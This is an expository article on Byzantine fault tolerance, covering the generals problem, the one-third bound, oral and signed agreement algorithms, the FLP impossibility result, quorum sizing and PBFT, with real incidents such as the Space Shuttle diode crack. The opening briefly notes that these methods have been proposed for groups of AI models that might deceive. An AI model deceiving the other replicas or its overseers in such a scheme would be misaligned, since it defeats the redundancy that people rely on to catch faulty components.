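# Byzantine fault tolerance and redundancy against malicious components

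## Replicas, faults and adversaries

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a system of several computers to keep working correctly while some of them behave arbitrarily, whether because of a broken part, a software bug or an attacker who has taken control. It is a subject in distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, and it grew out of work in the 1970s on computers that fly aircraft. Engineers now use its methods in airliners, spacecraft and blockchains, and some researchers have proposed them for groups of AI models, any of which might err or deceive.

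Byzantine fault tolerance builds on replication, in which several machines or programs, called replicas, run the same service so that it survives if some of them fail. Combining the replicas' outputs is difficult when some are wrong and nobody knows which.

### Three computers and a vote

The original motive for Byzantine fault tolerance was computer-controlled aircraft, according to Leslie Lamport's lecture slides *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*. After the oil embargo of the 1970s, designers could save fuel by making planes aerodynamically unstable, but only a computer can fly such a plane. If the computer stops for 20 milliseconds, the wings fall off. A backup computer solves the problem if the primary goes dead, but not if the primary keeps running and issues wrong commands. The control surfaces then receive "climb" from one computer and "dive" from the other, with no way to choose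 between them. Letting the backup switch off a faulty primary doesn't help, because a faulty backup could switch off a working primary.

With three computers, two can form a majority. Engineers call this arrangement triple modular redundancy. In Lamport's version, three motors move each control surface and any two can overpower the third, so the plane follows two healthy computers whatever the third does.

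However, Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that the vote works only if all the healthy computers produce the same output, which they will do if they use the same input. Two healthy computers that read the same sensor can get 10219 and 10220, and near a decision boundary that difference is enough to make one climb and the other dive. The natural fix is for the computers to exchange readings before deciding. If A reads 10217, B reads 10219 and C reads 10220, each ends up with the same three numbers and reaches the same decision. This works even when A is broken and sends 777 to both others, since B and C still hold identical sets.

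Redundancy with three computers can fail when the faulty one, A, sends 777 to B and 10777 to C. If each computer acts on the middle of its three values, B acts on 10219 and C on 10220, and in Lamport's example B dives while C climbs. The two healthy computers now disagree, so the faulty one has the deciding vote. Lamport grants that such a failure is highly improbable. But he cites a US aviation regulator's requirement that the probability of catastrophic failure be below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and neither engineering judgement nor ordinary testing can establish that a failure is that rare.

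### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A crash fault is one in which a component stops and does nothing further. A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may do anything, including sending different things to different observers. Since that includes crashing, a system that tolerates Byzantine faults also tolerates crashes. A component can also fail in a way that falls between the two, by giving a wrong value but giving the same one to every observer. Ethan Blanton (2026), in course slides on distributed systems, classes this as an ordinary failure and treats the consistency as what separates it from a Byzantine fault.

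Sending conflicting statements to different recipients is called equivocation, even when it is unintentional. For example, a wire carries a 1 as one voltage and a 0 as another, and a damaged circuit may drive the wire to a level in between, which one receiver reads as a 1 and another as a 0. Lamport and colleagues use this case to show that processors may get different values even if they all read their input from the same wire. They conclude that only communication among the processors themselves can guarantee a common value.

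Timing can produce the same effect. NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of such failures, describes tests of TTP/C, a data bus for cars and aircraft. Experimenters irradiated one of its controller chips with heavy ions, and in some runs the damaged chip transmitted slightly too early or too late. Receivers with slightly fast clocks accepted an early message, while those with slower clocks rejected it. The bus's membership logic then prevented the two groups from communicating, and in several runs the whole system eventually failed.

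### A cracked diode on the Space Shuttle

There is some dispute about how often Byzantine faults occur outside the laboratory. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003), Driscoll, Hall and colleagues complained of many misconceptions about the reality of these faults and collected observations from real systems. A clear case occurred in 2008.

The Space Shuttle carried four computers that ran the same flight software and compared results, with a fifth in reserve running different software. According to slides from the contractor United Space Alliance (2007), the first failure reduces the voting group to three, after which a two-out-of-three vote identifies a second failed computer. The scheme treats a computer that disagrees with the majority as broken.

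On 13 May 2008, during fuel loading for mission STS-124, computer 4 began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 also disagreed with all the others, and controllers stopped the countdown. During troubleshooting, the last two computers began to disagree with each other, so that no two of the four agreed. According to NASA, all four computers were working correctly. The fault was in a unit that collected sensor data and sent it to them. A crack through a diode in that unit had turned the diode, in effect, into a capacitor, which made some of the bits the unit sent weaker than they should have been. Whether a computer registered such a bit depended on the sensitivity of its receiver, which varies with manufacture, temperature and supply voltage. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver and so was the first to disagree. The others followed as the crack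 widened.

Goodloe and Pike, in *Toward Monitoring Fault-Tolerant Embedded Systems*, stress that the vote expelled two healthy computers, first 4 and then 2, and left the broken unit in service. (Their account of the last step differs slightly from NASA's, as they say computer 3 left the group after it read the unit's built-in test equipment.) NASA judged that four computers would have been enough to tolerate a Byzantine fault if the designers had written the fault-handling algorithms correctly. There had also been a warning in a laboratory about 25 years earlier, when a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data bus, the reflected signals formed a standing wave, and the four computers split two against two.

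Some failures described as Byzantine are of a simpler kind. On 2 November 2020 a network switch at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, failed partially for six minutes, and the company's customer interface had problems for more than six and a half hours. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* traces the trouble to a cluster of three machines in which node 1 could no longer reach node 3, the leader, while node 2 could still reach both. Node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, node 2 kept voting for node 3, and the cluster stopped accepting writes. The article calls this a Byzantine fault, but its postscript reports other specialists' objection that it was an omission fault, a narrower failure in which messages go missing and which much simpler protocols can handle. The objection seems right, since lost messages are enough to explain the trouble without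 any false ones.

The distinction matters because full protection takes a lot of resources. Most general-purpose cluster software does without it, and Lianza and Snook defend that choice, arguing that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement and debug.

### The threshold adversary

A designer cannot list all the ways a component might fail if it may do anything, so the theory limits the number of faulty components instead. In this report, n is the number of replicas and f is the largest number of them that may be faulty while the guarantees still hold. Pease, Shostak and Lamport set up the problem this way in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), with n isolated processors of which no more than a given number are faulty, and nobody knows which. Their algorithm has to make the healthy processors agree,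 but it need not identify the faulty ones.

Faulty components may also work together. In Ellis Michael's course slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, they can send any messages they like and collude to trick the healthy ones, and in the 1982 paper, a traitor can forge another traitor's signature. The faulty components can be modeled as under the control of a single attacker, called the threshold adversary, who has studied the protocol, takes over the f machines most useful to the attack, and directs them all at once. A protocol is correct in this model if it meets its guarantees for every choice of f machines and everything those machines might do.

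A reliability engineer more usually gives each component a probability of failure and calculates from there. Suppose that each of four computers fails in a given hour with probability p, independently of the others. For small p, the probability that two or more fail in that hour is about 6p². If p is one in a million, this is 6 × 10⁻¹², well within the aviation requirement. The calculation depends on the failures being independent. A shared cause that disabled two computers together once in a billion hours would raise the figure more than a hundredfold and break the requirement by itself. The method is also of little use against an attacker, who doesn't strike at random.

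The threshold model avoids both difficulties by leaving out likelihood. It guarantees that if at most f replicas are faulty, the healthy ones behave correctly, no matter why the others failed or what they do. The guarantee no longer holds if more than f replicas fail, and the model doesn't include how likely that is, so someone has to judge it by other means.

### Timing and signatures

Two further assumptions decide what a protocol can achieve, one of which concerns time. In the synchronous model, every message arrives within a known delay, so a machine that waits long enough can treat silence as a sign of failure. Lamport and colleagues state that this requires a known maximum time μ for producing and delivering a message, and clocks that differ by no more than a known amount τ. A message that a nonfaulty sender should begin to produce by time T on its own clock will arrive by T + μ + τ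 on the receiver's clock, so if nothing has arrived by then, the sender is faulty.

Treating lateness as failure is reasonable for a few computers on fixed wires inside an aircraft. On a busy network it is risky, because the protocol will write off healthy machines whenever traffic is slow. The partially synchronous model therefore assumes only that messages start to arrive within a bounded delay after some unknown moment. Before that moment, a slow machine is indistinguishable from a dead one. Designers respond by separating safety, which means that healthy replicas never contradict one another, from liveness, which means that the system eventually does what users ask of it. According to Curtis Dunham's slides *PBFT*, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol that Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999, is always safe and is live during periods of synchrony. A bad network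 can stall such a system, but it cannot make two healthy replicas commit to different results.

The other assumption is about whether machines can sign their messages. A digital signature is data attached to a message that, ideally, only the sender can produce and anybody can check. Without signatures, a machine that passes on a message can change it, and the recipient cannot tell whether the original sender or the messenger is at fault. With them, the recipient can detect the change. Equivocation also becomes easy to expose. In the 1982 paper's example, a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another. The lieutenants exchange their orders, find the same signature on both, and know that the commander is the traitor. Signatures do not stop a machine from lying about a value that only it has seen, such as a sensor reading, but they do reduce the number of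 machines a system needs. Without them, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty.

How strong a signature must be depends on the expected faults. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and taking the remainder after division by P, a power of two. A broken processor that doesn't hold the secret number has about one chance in P of producing the right result. Stopping an intelligent attacker requires real cryptography. Lamport, in his later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, regrets that most people missed this distinction. Engineers rejected signatures as too expensive and bought extra processors instead, even where a cheap signature would have been enough.

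### From flight computers to generals

The problem came from SRI International, a research institute in California that NASA paid in the 1970s to build a computer system for flying aircraft. The project became SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance). Somebody at SRI, probably John Wensley as Lamport recalls, realised that three processors were not enough to tolerate the failure of one, contrary to the accepted view. Lamport had come across such faults independently before he joined SRI, but he credits the people on SIFT with a much simpler statement of the problem. Each processor holds a private value, such as a clock reading. All the healthy processors must end up with the same list of values, and the entry for each healthy processor must be its true value.

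The 1980 paper solved this. By Lamport's account, Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and proved that fewer cannot work in general, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport contributed the version with signatures. The word "Byzantine" came two years later with *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which Lamport says was written mainly to give the problem a name. He thought Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about dining philosophers had received more attention than it deserved, and concluded that a problem needs a story. In his story, generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them are traitors. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, expecting that nobody in so closed a country would object, but changed the name after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians also lived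 elsewhere.

The story spread faster among computer scientists than among aircraft builders. In 1997 a former Boeing engineer, John Morgan, wrote to Lamport that he had found the work in 1986 and that Boeing's passenger-plane designers therefore took it into account. He added that the people at Boeing who worked on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand the problem.

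### Where the number f comes from

The designer chooses f. Goodloe and Pike use the term "maximum fault assumption" for the kind, number and arrival rate of faults under which a system is supposed to work. If faults exceed it, the system may do anything. Designers base the assumption on the reliability of the parts, the expected environment, the years of service and the cost, several of which they know only roughly when they have to decide. They also assume that the software contains no systematic faults. Goodloe and Pike speculate that the Shuttle's designers left Byzantine faults out because they thought them too rare to justify the added complexity. Such reasoning has some merit, since extra hardware also means more parts that can break.

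Diodes and wires have failure rates, even if the figures are open to dispute. There is no comparable rate for an attacker who has found a way into one replica, and if the next replica runs the same program, it may well have the same vulnerability. The assumption that at most f replicas fail therefore needs some other justification.

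## The one-third bound

Without signatures, fewer than one-third of the machines can be Byzantine, so surviving f faults takes at least 3f + 1 machines. That means four machines for one fault, seven for two and ten for three. Exchanging messages for longer does not lower this minimum. The bound depends on assumptions that an engineer can sometimes change. Signatures reduce the number of machines needed, but if the network has no limit on message delays, no number of machines can guarantee a decision.

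### The commander and his lieutenants

The original problem was to give all the healthy processors the same list of values. Lamport and colleagues reduced this to sharing one value from one sender, since the processors can repeat the procedure for each entry on the list. In their story, a commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and any of these people, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution to the Byzantine Generals Problem has to meet two conditions:

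- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys his order.

IC stands for interactive consistency, Pease and colleagues' name for the problem of the shared list. If the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2. If he is a traitor, IC2 does not apply, and the loyal lieutenants only have to follow the same order, whatever it is. In an aircraft, the commander is the unit that produces a reading, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. IC2 requires them to use the reading that a healthy unit sends, even if the reading is inaccurate.

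The bound applies to what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, whose contents the sender fully controls. They assume that every message arrives as sent (A1), that the receiver knows who sent it (A2), and that the receiver can detect a missing message (A3), which requires a synchronous network. A traitor therefore cannot interfere with messages between two other generals or stall the decision by keeping quiet, but he can still lie about what another general told him.

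### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose one of three generals may be a traitor. In one scenario, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to obey the loyal commander and attack.

In another scenario the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He cannot tell the two scenarios apart, so he must attack here too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because as far as he knows the commander may be loyal and Lieutenant 1 may be lying. This violates IC1, since the two loyal lieutenants follow different orders.

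Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this easy-to-follow argument, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They knew of no area of computer science or mathematics in which informal reasoning was more likely to cause errors. One gap is that the argument covers only a single exchange of reports, and a longer protocol might let Lieutenant 1 question the others until the traitor contradicts himself. Pease and colleagues had already ruled this out in 1980 by constructing three complete histories of messages, with no limit on the number of rounds. One group of processors cannot distinguish the first history from the third, and another group cannot distinguish the second from the third, so in the third history the two groups end up with different values.

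Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave a simpler rigorous method. Suppose that a protocol for three generals does exist. It consists of three programs, one for the commander (C) and one for each lieutenant (L1 and L2). Take two copies of each program and connect the six machines in a ring:

C – L1 – L2 – C′ – L1′ – L2′ – back to C

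Every machine has the neighbours that its program expects. L1, for instance, has a commander on one side and a copy of L2 on the other. Nobody claims that the ring solves any problem, but the six programs will do something when they run. Give C the order "attack" and C′ the order "retreat", and look at three neighbouring pairs:

- C and L1 see what they would see in a group of three whose other lieutenant is a traitor simulating the remaining four machines. Their commander is loyal and says "attack", so by IC2, L1 attacks.
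- L2 and C′ see what they would see if L1 were the traitor. Their commander says "retreat", so L2 retreats.
- L1 and L2 see what they would see if both were loyal and a treacherous commander behaved like C towards one and like C′ towards the other. By IC1 they must obey the same order.

These cannot all be true of a single run, so the protocol does not exist. The argument does not depend on what the messages contain or how many rounds there are, so it also rules out longer protocols.

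The ring also shows that the bound depends on one traitor convincingly impersonating four machines. Under proof of work, taking part requires computing power, so a traitor with one machine's worth may not be able to simulate four. For this reason, *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, leaves open whether agreement is possible under proof of work without registered keys.

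### From three generals to any number

The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose some protocol let 3m generals cope with m traitors, where m is the paper's letter for f. Lamport and colleagues call these generals Albanian to distinguish them from the three Byzantine generals. Each Byzantine general simulates a separate group of m Albanians, and the Byzantine commander's group includes the Albanian commander. If one Byzantine general is a traitor, at most m Albanians misbehave, so the protocol still works. All the Albanian lieutenants simulated by loyal generals then obey the same order, and each loyal Byzantine lieutenant obeys it too. This would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so no protocol can let 3m generals cope with m traitors.

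The same reasoning applies to replicas that share hardware, because the bound depends on the number of components that can fail separately. Without signatures, a hundred replicas spread over three computers cannot tolerate one Byzantine computer, since an attacker who controls the computer with the most replicas controls at least a third of them.

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower the bound of 3m + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander names. If three generals could manage this despite a traitor, they could also solve the original problem, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who obtained a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who obtained 1:50 or later would retreat. A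 lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other lieutenant and copy his decision, or retreat if he had not made one either. Two loyal lieutenants could never make opposite decisions at the first step, because their times differ by at most ten minutes.

### The oral-message algorithm

Four generals are enough to cope with one traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove this, and the general case of 3m + 1, with an algorithm called OM(m). In OM(0) the commander sends his order to every lieutenant, and each obeys what he receives, or retreats if he receives nothing. For larger m the algorithm calls itself:

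1. The commander sends his order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant takes the order he received, or "retreat" if none came, and acts as commander in OM(m − 1) to pass it on to the other lieutenants.
3. Each lieutenant now has n − 1 values, one directly from the commander and the rest from his colleagues. He obeys the majority, or retreats if there is no majority.

In an example with four generals and m = 1, Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders an attack. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, "attack" from Lieutenant 2 and "retreat" from Lieutenant 3, and he attacks. Lieutenant 2 is in the same position and also attacks, so IC2 holds.

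Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. All three lieutenants are loyal and relay what they heard, so each holds two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", and all attack. If the commander sent three different orders, none of them would find a majority and all would retreat by default. Lieutenant 1 still cannot tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying, but following the majority is correct in either case.

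In a flight computer, every processor takes a turn as commander. In Lamport's aircraft example, the faulty computer A sent 777 to B and 10777 to C. If a fourth computer, D, joins them, reads 10218 and gets 777 from A, then after the relays B, C and D hold the same three reports of A's value (777, 10777 and 777) and all record 777. Their lists are now identical, so any fixed rule for picking a middle value gives them the same result.

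The proof for larger m has two cases. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are traitors, and there are at least 3m lieutenants. That is more than OM(m − 1) needs, so all loyal lieutenants agree on each relayed value. They therefore hold the same list and take the same majority. If the commander is loyal, all m traitors may be lieutenants, which is one more than OM(m − 1) can tolerate while guaranteeing both IC1 and IC2. However, IC2 alone is easier to satisfy. OM(m) meets it against k traitors whenever there are more than 2k + m generals, and this weaker condition continues to hold at each level of the recursion.

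When there are more than m traitors, agreement can fail without any loyal general noticing. Suppose that, in the group of four, the commander and Lieutenant 3 are both traitors. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, and Lieutenant 3 tells each of them that he received the same order they did. Lieutenant 1 counts two votes for attack and Lieutenant 2 counts two for retreat. Each sees one dissenting report, just as he would if the other of these two lieutenants were the only traitor. Dolev, Fischer and colleagues (1982), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication*, regard this possibility as inherent in the Byzantine assumptions rather than a defect of a particular algorithm.

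### The cost in messages and rounds

OM(m) becomes expensive quickly. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) messages. Summing over all the rounds, with one value per message and the minimum number of generals, gives these totals:

| Traitors (m) | Generals (n) | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |
| 4 | 13 | 108,384 |

Machines can combine many of these values into one message, but the amount of information still grows exponentially with m. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) showed that this growth is avoidable. Their unsigned algorithm takes 4f + 4 rounds and at most on the order of n⁵ messages. Dolev and colleagues then reduced the number of rounds to 2f + 3.

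Their method replaces the nested relays with two thresholds. When f + 1 machines support a claim, at least one of them is correct, so a correct machine can safely add its own support. When 2f + 1 machines support it, at least f + 1 of them are correct, which is enough for the other correct machines to add their support too. The faulty machines may refuse to support anything, so the n − f correct machines must be able to reach 2f + 1 by themselves. This requires n to be at least 3f + 1, which is the one-third bound again.

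Dolev and Strong proved that any algorithm of this kind needs at least f + 1 rounds to guarantee agreement when n is greater than f + 1. This holds even with signatures, and even if the faulty machines only fail to pass messages on.

### The signed-message algorithm

The three-general proof depends on a traitor who can misreport an order. Lamport and colleagues therefore add unforgeable signatures as assumption A4. Signatures require some preparation in practice, and Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, states the result for parties that already have a public-key infrastructure, meaning that everyone knows in advance which key belongs to whom.

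The algorithm for signed messages, SM(m), works as follows:

1. The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order that is new to him adds it to his set of orders. If fewer than m lieutenants have signed the message, he adds his own signature and sends it to everyone who has not yet signed.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same fixed rule to his set. He obeys a lone order, retreats if the set is empty, and otherwise uses some agreed choice, such as the median.

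Signatures let Lieutenant 1 tell apart the two scenarios that confused him. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a treacherous Lieutenant 2 cannot forge the commander's signature on a "retreat" order. If the commander signs conflicting orders, his signatures prove that he is the traitor, and both lieutenants apply the rule to the same set of orders and do the same thing. Three generals are therefore enough to tolerate one traitor. The ring argument no longer applies either, because a traitor cannot simulate machines that sign with a loyal general's key.

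A traitor can still withhold an order from some lieutenants, but relaying ensures that any order one loyal lieutenant accepts reaches all the loyal lieutenants. Suppose the commander is a traitor and a loyal lieutenant accepts an order. If fewer than m lieutenants had signed it, he forwards it to the rest. If m had signed it, at least one of them is loyal, because at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors, and that loyal signer has already sent it to everyone.

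This proof needs a rule about timing. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes an attack on a two-round version without such a rule, in which the commander is the only traitor. The commander sends nothing in the first round, then sends a signed order to only a few lieutenants in the second. They accept it but have no time to pass it on, and the others receive nothing. Dolev and Strong's protocol prevents this by requiring an order that arrives in round k to carry k different signatures. An order accepted in the last round, f + 1, must therefore have at least one honest signer, who must have forwarded it earlier. Decentralized Thoughts notes that the 1982 description of SM(m) does not state this rule explicitly. A later passage in the 1982 paper sets a deadline for a message with k signatures of k(μ + τ) after the start, where μ is the longest message delay and τ the largest difference between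 clocks. A lieutenant who ignored messages that missed this deadline would be following much the same rule.

Signatures also reduce the number of messages and direct links that agreement requires. In Dolev and Strong's version, a machine forwards only the first two orders it receives, since two conflicting signed orders are enough to prove the sender faulty. The protocol takes f + 1 rounds and on the order of n² messages. With the minimum of 3m + 1 generals, the oral algorithm requires a direct link between every pair, but the signed one works if the loyal generals can reach one another through loyal intermediaries and there are enough rounds.

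### One sender or many inputs

With signatures, a synchronous network can therefore tolerate any number of traitors. If 98 of 100 generals are traitors, the two loyal ones will still agree on what the commander said. This guarantee applies to broadcast, in which one sender distributes one value.

Replicas often need consensus instead. Each replica starts with its own input, and all correct replicas must decide on the same value. If all correct replicas start with the same input, they must decide on that input. According to the notes for the University of Maryland's *CMSC 858K — Advanced Topics in Cryptography*, consensus is trivial given a broadcast channel if fewer than half of the participants are faulty, because each participant can broadcast its input and decide on the majority value.

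Without an honest majority, consensus in this sense is impossible even with perfect signatures. Suppose that any two of four replicas may be faulty. Replicas 1 and 2 start with "attack", replicas 3 and 4 start with "retreat", and all four follow the protocol. Replicas 1 and 2 cannot rule out that the other two are faulty and misreporting their inputs. In that case all the correct replicas started with "attack", so 1 and 2 must attack. By the same reasoning, 3 and 4 must retreat, so correct replicas disagree. Signatures cannot help, because a faulty replica would be misreporting only its own input, which it can sign with its own key.

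This difference explains an apparent conflict in the literature. Pease and colleagues prove that, with signatures, processors can build a consistent list despite any number of faults. In a later note on their paper, Lamport makes the weaker claim that 2f + 1 processors are enough. The list can be the same everywhere even if most of its entries are false, so a system that votes on it needs 2f + 1 processors.

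An honest majority also matters if users don't take part in the protocol. Decentralized Thoughts points out that Dolev and Strong's method fails for passive or offline clients once half or more of the servers are faulty. A server accepts a signed order partly because it arrived on time, but cannot prove the arrival time to a client who was not there.

### Agreement without a clock

All of these algorithms rely on machines being able to detect a missing message. In the asynchronous model, messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, and machines have no synchronized clocks. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in this model if even one machine may crash. This holds even though they assume that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, that no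 machine sends false information, and that the protocol succeeds if some machine eventually decides between 0 and 1.

In the proof, a configuration is the state of every machine together with the messages still in transit. A configuration is bivalent if the system can still end up at either 0 or 1.

Some starting configuration must be bivalent, meaning that the machines could still decide either 0 or 1. Otherwise, every set of inputs would fix the outcome in advance. The possible sets of inputs can be arranged in a line so that each differs from the next in one machine's input. Somewhere in the line, the outcome changes from 0 to 1 between two neighboring sets. If the machine whose input differs crashes before doing anything, the other machines have the same information in both cases and must reach the same decision, which contradicts the change in outcome.

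The system can then stay bivalent forever. Fischer and colleagues show that, from any bivalent configuration, the network can delay the oldest undelivered message until it can be delivered with both outcomes still possible. Otherwise, there would be a critical moment at which the order of two steps settled the outcome. Both steps would have to belong to one machine, because steps by two different machines lead to the same configuration in either order. But that machine might crash at that moment, and the others would have to decide without it. They could not commit to 0 or to 1, because the silent machine might only be slow, and its next steps could still lead to either outcome.

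By repeating this, the network produces an endless run in which every machine keeps working and every message arrives, but no machine reaches a decision. The protocol fails because it must allow for crashes, which it cannot distinguish from slowness.

Fischer and colleagues write that their theorem does not show that such problems are unsolvable in practice. They give a protocol that works if a majority of machines are running at the start and none stops later. They also suggest using better models of timing or a weaker requirement, such as termination with probability 1. Randomised protocols take the second approach: their machines toss coins, so the probability that the network keeps them undecided forever is zero.

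Coin flips can also reduce the number of rounds needed to reach agreement on a synchronous network. The protocol in *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* uses signatures and tolerates f faults among 2f + 1 machines. Regardless of f, it takes an average of 10 rounds against an attacker who chooses which machines to corrupt in advance, and 16 against a stronger one who chooses them as the protocol runs.

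### Thresholds by assumption

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out what is possible when messages start arriving on time only after some unknown moment. The table combines their results with the earlier ones and shows the number of replicas needed to tolerate f faults.

| Network and task | Crash faults | Byzantine faults, signed messages | Byzantine faults, unsigned messages |
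|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, broadcast from one sender | any n > f | any n > f | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
| Synchronous, consensus among many inputs | any n > f | n ≥ 2f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
| Partially synchronous, consensus | n ≥ 2f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 |
| Asynchronous, deterministic consensus | impossible, even for f = 1 | impossible, even for f = 1 | impossible, even for f = 1 |
| Asynchronous, randomised consensus | n ≥ 2f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 |

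Dwork and colleagues list signed synchronous consensus as possible with any number of faults, but note that in the algorithm behind this entry, a distinguished sender signs the initial values. That makes it closer to broadcast. In the partially synchronous row, signatures do not reduce the number of replicas needed, because a replica cannot safely wait for the slowest f replies, and some of the replies it does receive may be false.

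A designer who assumes that messages will arrive within a known time limit can therefore tolerate almost half of the replicas being faulty, and one who doesn't can tolerate almost a third. A single protocol can cover both cases, but tolerating more faults in one can mean tolerating fewer in the other. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) considers protocols with signatures that tolerate *s* faults on a synchronous network and *a* faults on an asynchronous one, where *s* is at least a third of the number of replicas, *n*. Such protocols exist only if *a* + 2*s* is less than *n*. With ten replicas, a protocol that tolerates four faults on a synchronous network can tolerate only one on an asynchronous network.

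## Running a service on replicas that may lie

Lamport's generals have to agree on a single command, but a file system or a bank's ledger has to answer a continuing stream of requests, and each reply may depend on everything that came before. The usual way to run such a service on several machines is state machine replication, in which every replica runs the same program on the same requests in the same order. Schneider (1990) is the standard tutorial on the method.

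### One order of requests

The program has to be deterministic, meaning a given request in a given state always produces the same new state and reply. If all correct replicas start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, their states and replies stay identical.

The order in which replicas process requests matters even when every machine is healthy. Suppose an account holds $100 and two requests arrive, one to withdraw $80 and one to withdraw $50. A replica that processes the $80 withdrawal first pays it, refuses the other and records a balance of $20. A replica that processes the $50 withdrawal first ends with a balance of $50. Most of the work in state machine replication therefore goes into agreeing on the order.

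Real programs often need some adjustment before they are deterministic. A file server stamps each file with the time of its last change, for example, and no two replicas' clocks match exactly. In the file system that Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built to test their protocol, one replica proposes a time. The others use that time or one tick more than the latest stamp so far, whichever is larger. (Determinism also means that a request that crashes one replica may crash them all.)

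### How large a quorum must be

A replica cannot wait to hear from all the others, because f of them may stay silent forever. It has to act on the word of a quorum, a set of replicas large enough that its joint statement binds the whole system. If q is the size of a quorum, two conditions apply:

- q can be at most n − f. Otherwise the faulty replicas could halt the service by saying nothing.
- Any two quorums must have more than f members in common, so that at least one shared member is correct. A correct replica will not support two different requests for the same place in the order.

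Two quorums of q replicas each share at least 2q − n members, because both are drawn from the same n replicas. The largest possible q is n − f, which gives a minimum overlap of n − 2f. This exceeds f only if n is at least 3f + 1.

With four replicas and one possible fault, a quorum has three members and any two quorums share at least two. With three replicas, a quorum can have only two members, and the single replica that two quorums share may be faulty and support a different request in each. If replicas can only crash, one shared member is enough because a crashed replica doesn't send conflicting messages, so 2f + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate f faults.

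Signatures do not change this arithmetic, because a faulty replica can sign both of its contradictory statements with its own key. Dwork and colleagues prove that 3f replicas are too few on a partially synchronous network even with perfect signatures. They divide the replicas into three groups, P, Q and R, of at most f members each, and compare three situations:

- Everyone starts with the value 0, and R is dead. P and Q cannot wait for R forever, so they decide on 0.
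- Everyone starts with 1, and P is dead. Q and R decide on 1.
- P starts with 0 and R with 1, and both are healthy, but the network delays every message between them. Q is faulty. It treats P as it would in the first situation and R as it would in the second, so P decides on 0 and R on 1.

Q does not need to forge anything. Its signatures may expose it once the delayed messages arrive, but P and R will already have decided by then. This proof does not apply to synchronous networks, where P and R could safely have waited for each other's messages.

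### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance with four replicas

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually called PBFT, uses 3f + 1 replicas and quorums of 2f + 1. One replica is the leader, and the others are its backups. A period under one leader is a view, and the leadership rotates in a fixed sequence. Take replicas 0, 1, 2 and 3, of which one may be faulty, with replica 0 as leader. A request passes through five steps:

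1. The client signs its request, adds a timestamp so that replicas can recognise a repeat, and sends it to the leader.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the leader gives the request the next sequence number, say 7, and announces this to the backups. A backup accepts the announcement only if it has not already accepted a different request as number 7 in this view.
3. In the prepare phase, each backup that accepted tells all the other replicas. A replica has prepared the request once it knows that three replicas, including the leader, support it as number 7.
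4. In the commit phase, each replica that has prepared the request tells all the others. A replica that has three of these commit messages, counting its own, executes the request as soon as it has executed everything with a lower number.
5. Each replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas report the same one. In general it waits for f + 1 matching replies, since at least one of them must come from a correct replica.

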